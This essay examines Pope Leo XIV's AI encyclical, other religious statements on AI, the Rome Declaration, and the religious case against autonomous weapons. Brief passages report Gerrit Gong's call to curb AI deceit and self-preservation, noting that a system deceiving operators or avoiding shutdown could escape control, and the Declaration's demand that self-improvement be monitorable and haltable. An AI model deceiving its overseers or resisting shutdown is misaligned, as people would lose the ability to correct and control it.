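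The claim is strongest for small and poor countries. If a country's tax office and hospitals run on a model from one foreign supplier, the government has little choice when the supplier raises its price or withdraws the service. Leo discusses this dependence in paragraphs 178 and 179, and he warned the legislators that innovation could become a new vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". He also described a quieter form of domination, in which algorithms determine who is seen, unaccountable platforms shape public debate, and employers put a system's efficiency above the dignity of its workers.

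Leo makes corporate power one of his starting points, whereas Francis and the doctrinal note of 2025 treated concentrated power as one worry among several. Francis told the G7 that the responsibility lay with politics, which is the usual papal remedy. But if companies are already stronger than many governments, most governments cannot oversee AI alone. Leo told the legislators that oversight can work at local, national and international levels. For a small country, the international level would probably matter most.

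### Accountability and pace

In paragraph 104, Leo repeats Francis's point that AI is not morally neutral. In paragraph 105 he draws the practical conclusion that people must be accountable at every stage. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly cuts off a disabled man's payments, leaving him with no income. The agency blames the software, the software company blames the records it trained the system on, and the office that kept the records says it never meant them for this purpose. Each is partly right. Accountability at every stage would mean that each organisation answers for its own part. Courts would also need a rule about who pays the man first, or he would have to pursue all three.

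Leo had cases like this in mind. At the launch he said he had heard "very troubling accounts" of algorithms that use prejudiced data and block people's access to healthcare, jobs and security. He cited no figures, and he described the encyclical as the result of listening to scientists, engineers, officials, parents and teachers. Such testimony can show that a harm exists, but it is a poor guide to how common the harm is or whether officials working without the software would have treated people better.

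In paragraph 106, Leo describes a slower pace as a form of responsible care. He also writes there that good government of AI requires "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility, a list he later read to the legislators. These requirements help to explain why pace matters, because parliaments take years to pass a law and inspectors need months to learn how a system behaves. If companies replace their systems every few months, inspectors' reports will describe systems that are no longer in use.

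Leo goes further than Francis in paragraph 107, where he asks for politics "capable of slowing things down". Francis had not made the power to slow development a test of good politics. Leo asks only for the ability, so a government could have that power and seldom use it, just as a medicines regulator can stop a drug trial but lets most of them proceed. He also doesn't specify what the government would slow, which might be research, the training of larger models or only their release to the public.

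His speech to the legislators three months later sounded milder. He told them their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", and he asked for laws that encourage creativity while protecting users from exploitation, preserving privacy and requiring transparency. The two texts are compatible, because guiding innovation sometimes means slowing it down. But politicians who oppose any delay can now quote the speech, while those who want a moratorium can quote the earlier text, which carries more weight.

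Leo also takes up alignment in paragraph 107, where he demands open discussion of the ethical frameworks that developers build into their systems. He told the legislators that no single ideology or interest should dictate those values.

### Data as a shared good

In paragraph 108, Leo treats data as a shared good. The idea comes from the Catholic teaching that God meant the earth's goods for everyone. In one respect it suits data better than land, because any number of researchers can study the same rainfall records without using them up, while two farmers cannot plough the same field for different crops. Economists call goods like data nonrival, and they generally see a loss to society when an owner withholds one from people who could use it without depriving anyone else.

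One reason for caution is that somebody has to pay for collecting and cleaning the data, and a company that must share the results with its competitors may not bother. Another is that much of the most valuable data is about people. A hospital's scans could help doctors everywhere detect cancer, but the patients never agreed to let everyone see them. Leo made clear to the legislators that he also wants privacy, so "shared" cannot mean open to all. It would have to mean something like a trust, in which an independent body lets researchers use the scans under rules and ensures that the patients' communities get some of the benefit. The public platform on AI that Francis proposed to the Paris summit could have housed such an arrangement, although he did not describe one.

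### What "disarming" means

Leo's best-known demand, in paragraph 110 of the encyclical, is to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from military, commercial and geopolitical races for dominance. A company that rushes out a chatbot for children because a rival is about to do the same is in such a race. Leo applies the idea to warfare itself in paragraphs 197 to 200.

Leo knew the word "disarm" would sound harsh. At the launch he said he had chosen it deliberately because the moment needed words that attract attention and awaken consciences. It also fits the way he has spoken since the evening of his election, when he wished the crowd in St Peter's Square a peace that was "unarmed and disarming". In May 2026 he said AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

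Leo compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He argued that both technologies are powerful enough to need moral judgment and public control, and that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. The comparison is reasonable morally but has problems as a practical model. Inspectors can verify nuclear disarmament, at least roughly, because warheads are physical objects and the material in them is scarce and hard to make. AI would be harder to verify because a model that helps a logistics firm plan deliveries may also help an army plan an attack, and a copy of it fits on a few disks. Inspectors would probably begin with the large data centres where companies train the most capable models, because these are easier to find and count.

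Leo asks companies to stop letting the race with their competitors determine what they build and when. He accepts private enterprise and does not ask them to give up their commercial motives, which they could not do in the way a country gives up its warheads. No single company can easily leave the race while its competitors carry on, so the demand in paragraph 110 depends on the political power to slow things down in paragraph 107.

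"Disarming, however, is not enough," Leo said at the launch. "We must build." He told listeners not to fear AI and called it a possible "construction site" where technical progress comes to serve human life.

Leo criticises transhumanism in paragraphs 115 to 117, as the doctrinal note had done. At the launch, he explained that nobody can be reduced to "productivity, to cognitive performance, or to mere data", because every person has a freedom and an inner life that no machine can replace. On this view, improving a person's performance cannot increase their worth.

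A transhumanist could accept that and still want a better memory, just as people who believe in equal dignity still wear glasses. Leo's argument works best against the claim that enhanced people would be superior or ordinary people obsolete. It is much weaker against someone who wants an implant to treat dementia, and it leaves unclear when treatment becomes the kind of ambition he rejects.

### What an encyclical adds

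The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* argues that the encyclical is new mainly in its scope and authority, and that Leo did more than add AI to Catholic social doctrine as an extra theme. No earlier pope had devoted an encyclical to AI, but Francis had already criticised the technocratic paradigm in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, and much of what Leo says about human dignity and discrimination was already in *Antiqua et Nova*.

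Leo already draws on *Magnifica Humanitas* in his later statements. He quoted it by paragraph number to legislators in August, referred to it again with Nobel laureates in December, and took the theme of the next World Day of Peace from its central demand. Francis's statements on AI were spread over messages, speeches and letters, so a bishop or a Catholic member of parliament who wanted the Church's position had to assemble it from them.

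### Objections and replies

The AI industry's reactions were mixed. At the launch, Leo thanked Chris Olah of Anthropic and accepted his invitation "to walk together". Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, was less sympathetic to the pope's criticism of AI in warfare. RTÉ reported that he told reporters "We're all for peace," but said Europe needed its own capabilities because its adversaries were using AI. Mistral presents itself as the European alternative to American suppliers, so Mensch has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this does not make it wrong.

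Leo had in effect answered Mensch the previous December by calling military deterrence irrational. Mensch is asking what one country should do when its rivals are arming, and a country that holds back alone may well be less safe. Leo is considering all the countries together. Each can make Mensch's argument about the others, so they all end up spending more without becoming safer. An agreement that every side could verify would address both concerns. Until one exists, a European defence minister will probably find Mensch's argument more useful, because it concerns a decision the minister can make.

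Transformer's critique, which rated the encyclical below the 2025 note on catastrophic risk, came from almost the opposite direction.

The sharpest disagreement was with Washington. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that fears about AI's danger to humanity were a "hoax", and he has called efforts to limit the technology a conspiracy by his opponents. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more moderate. According to Arab News' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom scenarios are not ‘fake news’*, he wanted to balance innovation and oversight but warned that the United States could lose the AI race to China if it decided to "hyper-regulate". Mensch made the same argument about Europe; in Johnson's version, the rival is China.

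### September 2026

Leo answered Trump within days. He had sent his AI4Peace message on 21 September, and on 25 September he flew to France for a four-day visit. Angelus News reported in *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* that he warned against losing humanity in a "paradise of machines" in a speech that day to President Emmanuel Macron and the diplomatic corps.

On the flight home on 28 September, a reporter asked what the United States and China in particular should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. Leo said that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. Without naming Trump, he also suggested that some people called those concerns fake for financial or some other kind of benefit, according to the fuller quotation in International Business Times' *Pope Leo Rebuts Trump, Says AI Safety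 Fears Are Not 'Fake News'*.

Leo said the goal was to make sure that AI could never destroy humanity or "remove humanity from the conversation". He said he was "relatively optimistic" because enough people were seriously working on the problem, and he warned against letting power, competition and the race towards artificial general intelligence decide how the technology develops. His comment about AI destroying humanity went a little beyond the Vatican's doctrinal note, which attributed the fear of extinction to some researchers. Leo raised the possibility himself, though in an unscripted answer on an aeroplane.

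News outlets ran quite different headlines about the same few minutes of remarks. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Says He's Not Losing* (2026) led with his statement that he was not losing sleep over an AI apocalypse, while ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) led with his disagreement with Trump. A reader who saw only one headline could have taken Leo for a sceptic or an alarmist. Dulle's headline in *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026) was fairer because it also included his warning that people cannot just sit back.

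News outlets reported one of Leo's remarks differently. Leo said he had read that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had announced a possible way to put guardrails into certain AI models. Arab News reported that he added, "He's the same one, however," who says there should be no limits and no government regulation. Angelus News printed "There is no one, however," which would turn a criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, into a claim that everybody accepts regulation. The Arab News version is much more likely. It follows naturally from what Leo had just said, and International Business Times also took the remark to be about Huang. Leo had also just been answering people who opposed regulation, so he could hardly have thought that nobody did. It is less certain that he was fair to Huang, who had told CBS News that month that he agreed with Trump that safety concerns were overblown,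 a weaker claim than that there should be no limits.

Leo was friendlier towards other people in the industry. On the flight to France he had told a reporter that many AI leaders were "very much open" to making sure that AI does not displace or destroy humanity, and that good things were at least beginning (Aleteia's *Flying to France, Pope Leo addresses US issues* (2026)). He knew this through a study group that the Vatican had set up in May 2026, which he calls a commission. Its original job was only to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City and examine the risks and benefits. After the encyclical came out, people from many fields contacted the Vatican, and the commission now talks to AI leaders as well.

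These contacts give the Vatican expertise it lacks, but they fit awkwardly with the encyclical, in which Leo wrote that companies hold too much power and need independent oversight. An executive who tells a papal commission that he cares about humanity gives up none of that power, and the executives most willing to talk to the Vatican are probably those who already agree with it. A company would give better evidence of openness by accepting an outside check it did not want.

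### Nobel laureates and the next peace message

Other peace campaigners have adopted Leo's vocabulary. In July 2026 more than 200 Nobel laureates, scholars, AI experts and former heads of state met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, to draft a declaration on a "disarmed and disarming peace" in the age of AI and nuclear weapons. Two cardinals addressed them, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinals address Nobel laureates, scholars at Castel Gandolfo gathering* (2026). One, Fabio Baggio of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, said that innovation often moves faster than reflection and that the world needs shared principles to guide it.

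A separate summit of Nobel Peace laureates on AI opened in Rome in early December. The guests included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. At the press conference beforehand, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau, a federation of peace groups, called AI, nuclear weapons and climate change immediate existential threats, and the speakers mentioned estimates of up to a 20% chance of human extinction (WLTV's *Preserving humanity in the age of AI*). Gerson thought the most concrete danger was that a misjudgment could start a nuclear war if nuclear powers build AI into their military operations.

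Leo was more restrained when he received the laureates on 2 December. He called AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, repeating a description from the encyclical, and asked them to extend their work for peace to the responsible development and use of technology. According to Infobae's *El papa pide a los premios Nobel que ayuden* (2026), he warned that AI could become an instrument of "division, domination or violence" but did not mention extinction. He told the laureates that their own experience was evidence that people can be reconciled even after violence and injustice. That experience is a reason to ask for their help with the political side of disarming AI, where rivals have to learn to trust an agreement, but it is less relevant to the technical side, which most peace laureates understand no better than he does.

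By then the Vatican had announced the theme of his message for 1 January 2027 but had not yet released the text. Mares reported in August that the theme, which includes the phrase "Politics as Preventive Responsibility", emphasizes the moral responsibility of political leaders. The word "preventive" makes this demanding, because politicians usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people, when there are victims to point to and voters who want something done. Leo is asking them to act earlier, against harms that may never come, and to accept drawbacks that their voters will notice.

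## What other churches and religions have said

The Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution on AI at its 2023 annual meeting in New Orleans. Leo XIV can commit the Catholic Church to a position on AI by signing a letter, but the Convention has to hold a vote. Its churches send delegates, called messengers, to debate resolutions at the meeting each June.

### Southern Baptists

The convention's policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), had already led a wider group of evangelicals in drafting a statement of principles on AI in 2019. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, Christianity Today (2019) reported. Each of its twelve articles contains an affirmation and a denial. On war, according to the ERLC's summary, the signers accept military AI that follows love of neighbour and the principles of just war, the conditions under which many Christian thinkers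 have allowed states to fight. They deny that anyone can pass moral blame to a machine. By that principle, an officer who orders a strike on a computer's advice is as responsible for the deaths as one who chose the target himself.

In its 2023 resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, the Southern Baptist Convention asked "civic, industry, and government leaders" to develop, regulate and use AI with the utmost care. It based this request on the belief that God made human beings in his image, gave them the ability to build things like AI, and holds them alone responsible for what they build. It also complained that people often deploy technology "merely to maximize profit, efficiency, and productivity", which is close to what Francis meant by the technocratic paradigm. The convention did not mention war in the resolution, and it proposed no law, regulator or limit.

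They expected AI to surpass human ability in some ways, and warned that it could have "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes". They also professed that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way", and that no invention can usurp his power. This belief would not rule out a disaster that killed a large part of humanity, though some readers might take it to mean that AI cannot kill everyone. Christians who hold it still build hospitals, knowing that God has allowed plagues and wars.

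Richard Land, who led the ERLC for 25 years, wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that resolutions, though not binding, are a serious indicator of Southern Baptist consensus at the time they are passed. The messengers passed this resolution overwhelmingly, about six months after ChatGPT came out.

Since then, Southern Baptists have paid more attention to what AI does inside churches. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for congregations, works through cases such as a church founder with a second job who wants help with his sermons, and teenagers who have never written a school paper without a chatbot. The guide tells pastors to study the Bible passage themselves before turning to AI, because preparing a sermon is supposed to change the preacher as well as inform the congregation. A pastor who reads out a lightly edited AI draft has skipped that preparation, however good the draft is. The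 guide also objects to chatbots that call themselves "I", and warns Christians against letting a machine take the place of friends.

In June 2026, two weeks after Leo presented his encyclical, the messengers adopted eleven resolutions. None was about AI, going by the list in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). The closest was about the church in a digital age. Under the committee's proposed wording, published in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026), digital tools may support a church but cannot replace its gatherings, and pastors should not administer baptism or the Lord's Supper online.

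### Latter-day Saints

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has nearly 18 million members, according to Deseret News (2026), and a central leadership that can instruct all of them. In this respect it is much more like the Catholic Church than the Southern Baptists are. In December 2025 its leaders added guidance on AI to the General Handbook, which sets out how local leaders and members should run the church.

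The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers members' own use of AI. Under this guidance, members may use AI for research and editing, but it cannot replace the effort and spiritual guidance that go into a talk, lesson, prayer or blessing, or "meaningful relationships with God and others". Latter-day Saints believe that God gives personal revelation to people who work to receive it, so a member who asks a chatbot to write a blessing has not done that work. The ERLC makes nearly the same argument about sermons.

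Leaders of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints are also hopeful about AI. Their *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence* says the technology has significant potential to help with "God's work of salvation and exaltation", as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the sources God has appointed.

Gerrit Gong, one of the Latter-day Saints' Twelve Apostles, told a summit on AI ethics in Athens on 26 May 2026 that AI might equal or surpass people at many cognitive tasks within two to five years, Church News reported. He also warned that a "winner takes all" race could separate AI from human dignity and morality, according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026). His principles for designers included preserving people's ability to pause before a decision and reducing AI's tendencies towards deceit, "will-to-power" and self-preservation. Safety researchers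 test for these tendencies because people could lose control of a system that deceives its operators or avoids being switched off.

Gong's main remedy is to give AI a "moral compass" that draws on the wisdom of many faiths. He does not trust companies or governments to set it on their own, and he wants researchers from several traditions to keep testing the models. Such tests could show whether a chatbot describes Judaism or Islam fairly. They would reveal much less about whether it deceives people, because a system can explain honesty well and still lie. Gong also did not say who could stop a company whose model failed, whereas Francis had at least given that job to politicians.

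### A joint Christian and Jewish statement

On 23 October 2025, a group of Christian and Jewish leaders signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence in Rome, at a meeting hosted by the American Security Foundation. They reasoned that people bear the image of their Creator, and so have dignity and a "capacity to co-create with the Divine". According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, they asked for AI that is accurate and transparent, protects privacy and security, and serves human dignity and the common good. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children.

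The signers told believers to "refuse to idolize or worship AI". In both religions, idolatry means putting something people made in God's place. Many people now ask chatbots what to do about a marriage or a dying parent, and the signers complained that human judgment is already being subordinated to AI systems that sound authoritative. Accepting a moral verdict because it comes from AI is close to the idolatry the prophets condemned.

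They also drew a "red line" at superintelligence, saying that people must not develop it until they agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the broader public. The public call that religious figures and scientists signed the same month contains a similar conditional prohibition. The signers did not explain how to establish that the public wanted superintelligence.

The Christian signers include Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many American churches, and Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, a Christian group that works on faith and science. In a separate article, Torjesen called for a ban on using AI to wage war autonomously. The Jewish signers whom Christian Daily names are Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute, a research and education centre, and Rabbi David Bashevkin of 18Forty, a media project about Jewish thought. Both are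 respected teachers, but their signatures are not a rabbinic ruling.

### The Rome Declaration of July 2026

Another document signed in Rome has a much wider range of supporters. Nobel laureates and others met at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026 and ended their assembly on the 16th at Rome's city hall, where participants signed *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). The press called this text the Rome Declaration. It is a different document from the Rome Call of 2020.

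The participants drafted the Rome Declaration partly in working groups. One group discussed AI regulation and possible talks between the United States, Russia and China, according to the Australian National University's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*. A foundation led by Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, a retired Vatican diplomat, helped the organisers, as did about a dozen other institutions, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026). One was Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked against nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) credits Leo's encyclical as the inspiration. Another was Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist lay movement from Japan, whose representative Yoshiyuki Nagaoka spoke at a session on faith, according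 to Soka Gakkai's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) counted 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers among the participants. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reported that the guests included experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration has no list of signatories, only a statement that the participants adopted it. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) confirms two participants, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, both Nobel Peace Prize winners. An expert's presence does not commit an AI company to the declaration, and the declaration is not papal teaching, although the Vatican was the host.

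The participants set out six principles. Their main requests on AI and nuclear weapons are these:

- Developers should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour, and be liable if the models break them.
- No organisation should begin fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor the process and halt it.
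- Governments, companies and international organisations should make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible through verification and testing. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.
- States should adopt a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and an automated system should never make the final decision to launch.
- Nuclear powers should negotiate the elimination of their weapons within an agreed period.

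These requests are far more specific than anything the Southern Baptists or Latter-day Saints have asked of governments, though several have gaps. A company liable for breaking its published principles has a reason to publish vague ones. The condition on self-improvement depends on what counts as being able to halt a system, since any laboratory can claim it could cut the power. The participants do not define "reckless", so a general could describe almost any integration as careful. The rule about the final launch decision is much clearer, and an inspector would at least know what to ask. The participants want the means of slowing down in place but do not say when anyone should use them, which is almost exactly Leo's position in the encyclical.

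The longer title that the press used also mentions autonomous weapons, but none of the six principles deals with them outside the nuclear context. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who runs the diocese of Rome on the pope's behalf, went further at the signing, saying that decisions about life and death must stay under "full, responsible, and meaningful human control", according to Castellano Lubov (2026), *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*.

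The declaration contains very little religion, even though it came out of the pope's summer residence. The participants cite Leo and "values shared across religious traditions" but never mention God, and they close with a line from Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, a famous critic of Christianity. Leaving out theology let physicists, cardinals and Buddhists sign the same declaration, but believers who doubt its demands will find no argument from their own faith for accepting them.

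### Shared demands from different beliefs

Agreement on shared principles is common in interfaith work. Leaders from Buddhism, Hinduism and other religions signed the Rome Call at Hiroshima in July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counted eleven world religions at the event. The signatures show that these leaders accept the same principles, but not that they accept them for the same reasons. Those reasons matter when a new case comes up.

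Catholics, Southern Baptists and the signers of the joint statement usually argue from the belief that people are made in the image of God. On that view, an employer who treats workers as costs to remove misjudges what they are. Francis and the evangelicals of 2019 shared this belief but reached different policies on weapons. Francis asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, while the evangelicals applied the ordinary rules of just war to military AI.

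Stewardship is the belief that people look after the world on God's behalf. Muslims have a close equivalent in the Quranic idea of the *khalifa*, a trustee on earth who must answer to God for how he used what he received. Stewardship gives believers a reason both to build AI and to be careful with it. The ERLC calls the creation of AI systems a good gift from God, so long as profit and convenience stay within a larger concern for human dignity. Someone who reasons this way will probably ask for rules and accountability before a ban, because a trustee who leaves a useful gift unused has also failed.

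Buddhists more often begin with suffering and how to reduce it. This also supports restraint in war, and Soka Gakkai has campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1957. But anyone who judges AI only by the suffering it causes or prevents must seriously consider the claim that accurate weapons would kill fewer bystanders. Francis could set that claim aside because he objected to the weapons on moral grounds. Buddhists have another reason to refuse such weapons, because their first precept forbids killing by any means.

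Nearly everyone agrees that wisdom should come before power. Gong, for example, said that people must make AI "as morally good as we make it powerful". The disagreement is about where to find that wisdom. The Southern Baptist messengers affirmed that the Bible is "more than sufficient" for any ethical question AI raises. Gong's examples of the best human thought included Socrates, Confucius and the Persian poet Omar Khayyam. He wants chatbots to represent every faith fairly, while the ERLC warns pastors that AI systems may favour interpretations contrary to Baptist convictions. Even if a chatbot gave each religion equal respect, a Baptist parent might not want it teaching a child about God.

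Americans wrote most of these church documents, and most of those Americans were Protestants or Latter-day Saints. Readers cannot infer from their views what the Church of England, the Orthodox churches, or Muslim, Hindu, Sikh and Baha'i bodies teach about AI.

### Who talks about catastrophe

The Southern Baptists and Latter-day Saints speak to their own members mainly about worship, relationships, study and honest work. Catastrophic risk comes up in the Rome Declaration, in the joint statement's red line and, more briefly, in Gong's speech. All three came out of conferences about AI. The same foundation sponsored the meetings in Rome in 2025 and in Athens, and researchers from leading AI companies attended the one at Castel Gandolfo. There are only a few documents, but religious leaders seem to discuss extreme risks mostly when they meet people who already worry about them.

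A handbook for local congregations would be an odd place to discuss recursive self-improvement, and leaving it out does not make the concern less sincere. But it does mean that a church member may never hear about the subject in a sermon, even if the head of their denomination has signed a statement on it. Leo's encyclical is unusual because it puts the pace and control of AI into a teaching document that priests and Catholic schools are supposed to use.

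### Whether a machine could matter morally

The traditions differ most over whether an AI system could ever deserve moral concern for its own sake. In 2019, evangelicals denied that AI will ever have "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image-bearers". Their reasoning also protects vulnerable people. In 2026 the Southern Baptists also considered a resolution on disability that described a person's worth as "undiminished" by intellectual differences. If worth does not depend on ability, a machine cannot gain it by becoming more capable. People who base human worth on intelligence may have to rank human beings by it and accept that intelligent software has worth too.

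However, the evangelicals denied only that a machine could be *equal* to a person. Most Christians believe that dogs do not bear God's image but that torturing them is wrong. If a machine could feel pain, the evangelicals' denial would not settle whether people could treat it however they liked. The Vatican's doctrinal note comes closer to settling this, because it holds that even a very capable AI would only be carrying out functions.

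Buddhist ethics extends concern to all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel, and does not give a special rank to creatures made in a god's image. A Buddhist would therefore want to know whether anything in the machine can suffer. Many would say no, since a computer has no body or senses of the kind that Buddhist texts connect with feeling. Evidence could change that answer, but no discovery about a machine's inner life would persuade the evangelicals of 2019 that it was a person's equal. If a company wanted to delete a model that seemed to be in distress, the evangelicals would first consider what the deletion meant for human beings, while a Buddhist would have reason to investigate the distress before anyone deleted the model.

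## The religious case against autonomous weapons

The Vatican holds that software only carries out functions, and that a machine therefore cannot have a person's worth. For much the same reason, it opposes letting a machine decide to kill. Papal diplomats have made this argument at the United Nations since 2014, and it is the part of Catholic teaching on AI that comes closest to a specific law.

### Why a machine may not decide to kill

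The argument has four steps:

1. Killing a person, even lawfully in war, requires a moral judgement.
2. Making a moral judgement requires a conscience and the ability to answer for the result.
3. A machine has neither.
4. Therefore nobody may hand a machine the decision to kill.

Francis wrote in section 6 of his 2024 peace message that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" and that programming cannot reproduce the human capacity for moral judgement. The Holy See gave fuller reasons in a position paper for a UN weapons conference in November 2026. According to Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, the Holy See argued that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people".

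The need for judgement is clearest in the rules that armies already accept. Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. No formula determines how many civilian deaths would be disproportionate to the value of destroying a bridge, so an officer has to decide. In its paper, the Holy See said that such decisions require good faith and prudence. It also said that obeying the law is not enough, because the law does not settle whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all (RIIAL's *Santa Sede* carries a Spanish summary).

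Conscience can also stop a soldier from firing when the law allows it. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, had a clear shot at an enemy who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers. A weapon built to attack enemy soldiers would have fired, but Orwell did not, because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature and no longer just a fascist.

The first step is hard to apply because it is unclear whether each victim needs a separate judgement. If so, the argument rules out artillery, since a gunner who shells a trench does not judge each man in it, and the Church has never condemned artillery as such. If one general judgement is enough, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a battlefield has already made it. The Holy See takes a position in between, saying that whoever authorises force must consider the context, the system's limitations and the foreseeable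 consequences. A gunner knows roughly where and when his shell will land, but a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where, and so has much less to base a judgement on.

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, defended the third step in March 2024. He said that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot think, feel, decide or answer for their actions, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). This is a claim about what a machine is, so no test of a weapon's accuracy could refute it, and few people would say that today's targeting software has a conscience.

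Even if a machine cannot answer for a death, its users may be able to. The evangelicals of 2019 put the blame on people, and the Holy See now says that those who design, train, authorise and use these systems must answer for them. If people can answer for these deaths, the argument about responsibility is much weaker, and the religious case has to rest mainly on conscience. However, it is hard to hold people accountable for what they could not have foreseen, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit.

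The moral objection to autonomous weapons does not require belief in God. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line, and objects that the person who authorises such an attack never has to "look the killing in the eye". Catholics add that even an enemy deserves that attention because he has a dignity nobody can take from him. Nass's commentary *Machines must never decide over life and death* (2026) argues from both this dignity and conscience.

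### Leo's criteria and a queue of targets

Leo takes up the argument in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes him as writing that nobody may delegate lethal force to "opaque or automated processes" and that it must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". He gives three criteria: responsibility must be traceable to particular people, those people must have time to judge, and civilians must be protected. The US bishops' conference (USCCB), in its summary of paragraph 200, also lists a demand that the whole international community establish a shared framework to curb the arms race and spare civilians and infrastructure.

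Suppose an army's software proposes 100 targets an hour to five officers, who must approve each one before anyone fires. If they split the work, each officer has three minutes per target. A proper review takes 20 minutes, because the officer has to watch recent footage, find out who else is in the building and ask a colleague for a second opinion. At that rate, the team can review 15 targets an hour. The officers must either delay the other 85 or approve them with almost no review.

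If the officers approve everything, the army meets the first criterion only on paper. Each strike has an officer's name on it, but he had no real chance to check the target, so much of the blame belongs to the commander who set the pace. The army clearly fails the second criterion. Whether it protects civilians depends on the software. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the army makes about ten mistaken attacks an hour, because its officers catch hardly any of the errors.

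In its paper of November 2026, the Holy See says that officers need a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse it, and that when the pace of operations makes this impossible, nominal supervision is not control. To comply, the army would have to limit the software to 15 proposals an hour or employ 34 officers. Limiting the software carries a military risk, since some of the targets left waiting may be rocket launchers about to fire. The Holy See accepts that risk when it says that speed must not be the supreme criterion.

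The example is plausible. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts check targets independently.

The software in this example is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because a person approves every strike. A treaty that banned only weapons that attack without approval would not cover it. Leo's criteria go further than the ban the Vatican has asked for, and they cover a practice that armies can adopt with much less public notice.

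### A separate argument about the start of wars

Popes and their diplomats often combine the moral argument with a prediction that AI will make wars easier to start. In February 2026, for example, Monsignor Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, moral judgement disappears along with the burden of responsibility, "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict" (Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026)).

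The moral argument does not depend on this prediction, which also applies to weapons that the moral argument permits. A drone with a human pilot leaves the decision to a person, but it still lets a government attack without risking its own troops. Human control therefore satisfies the moral argument, while only fewer weapons, or agreed limits on their use, would address the predicted harm.

Evidence for the prediction is mixed. The United States used drones for years in parts of Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia where it was unwilling to send many soldiers, which suggests that remote weapons allowed some attacks that would not otherwise have happened. But after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if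 the aircraft had carried a crew.

The Holy See's newer worry is speed. It warned in November that programming errors, cyberattacks or unexpected interactions between opposing algorithms could cause rapid escalation that nobody controls. For example, two border-defence systems might each treat the other's response as an attack and exchange fire before either government knew. This seems a stronger argument than the one about casualties, because a war could start without either government wanting one.

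### What Leo wrote about just war

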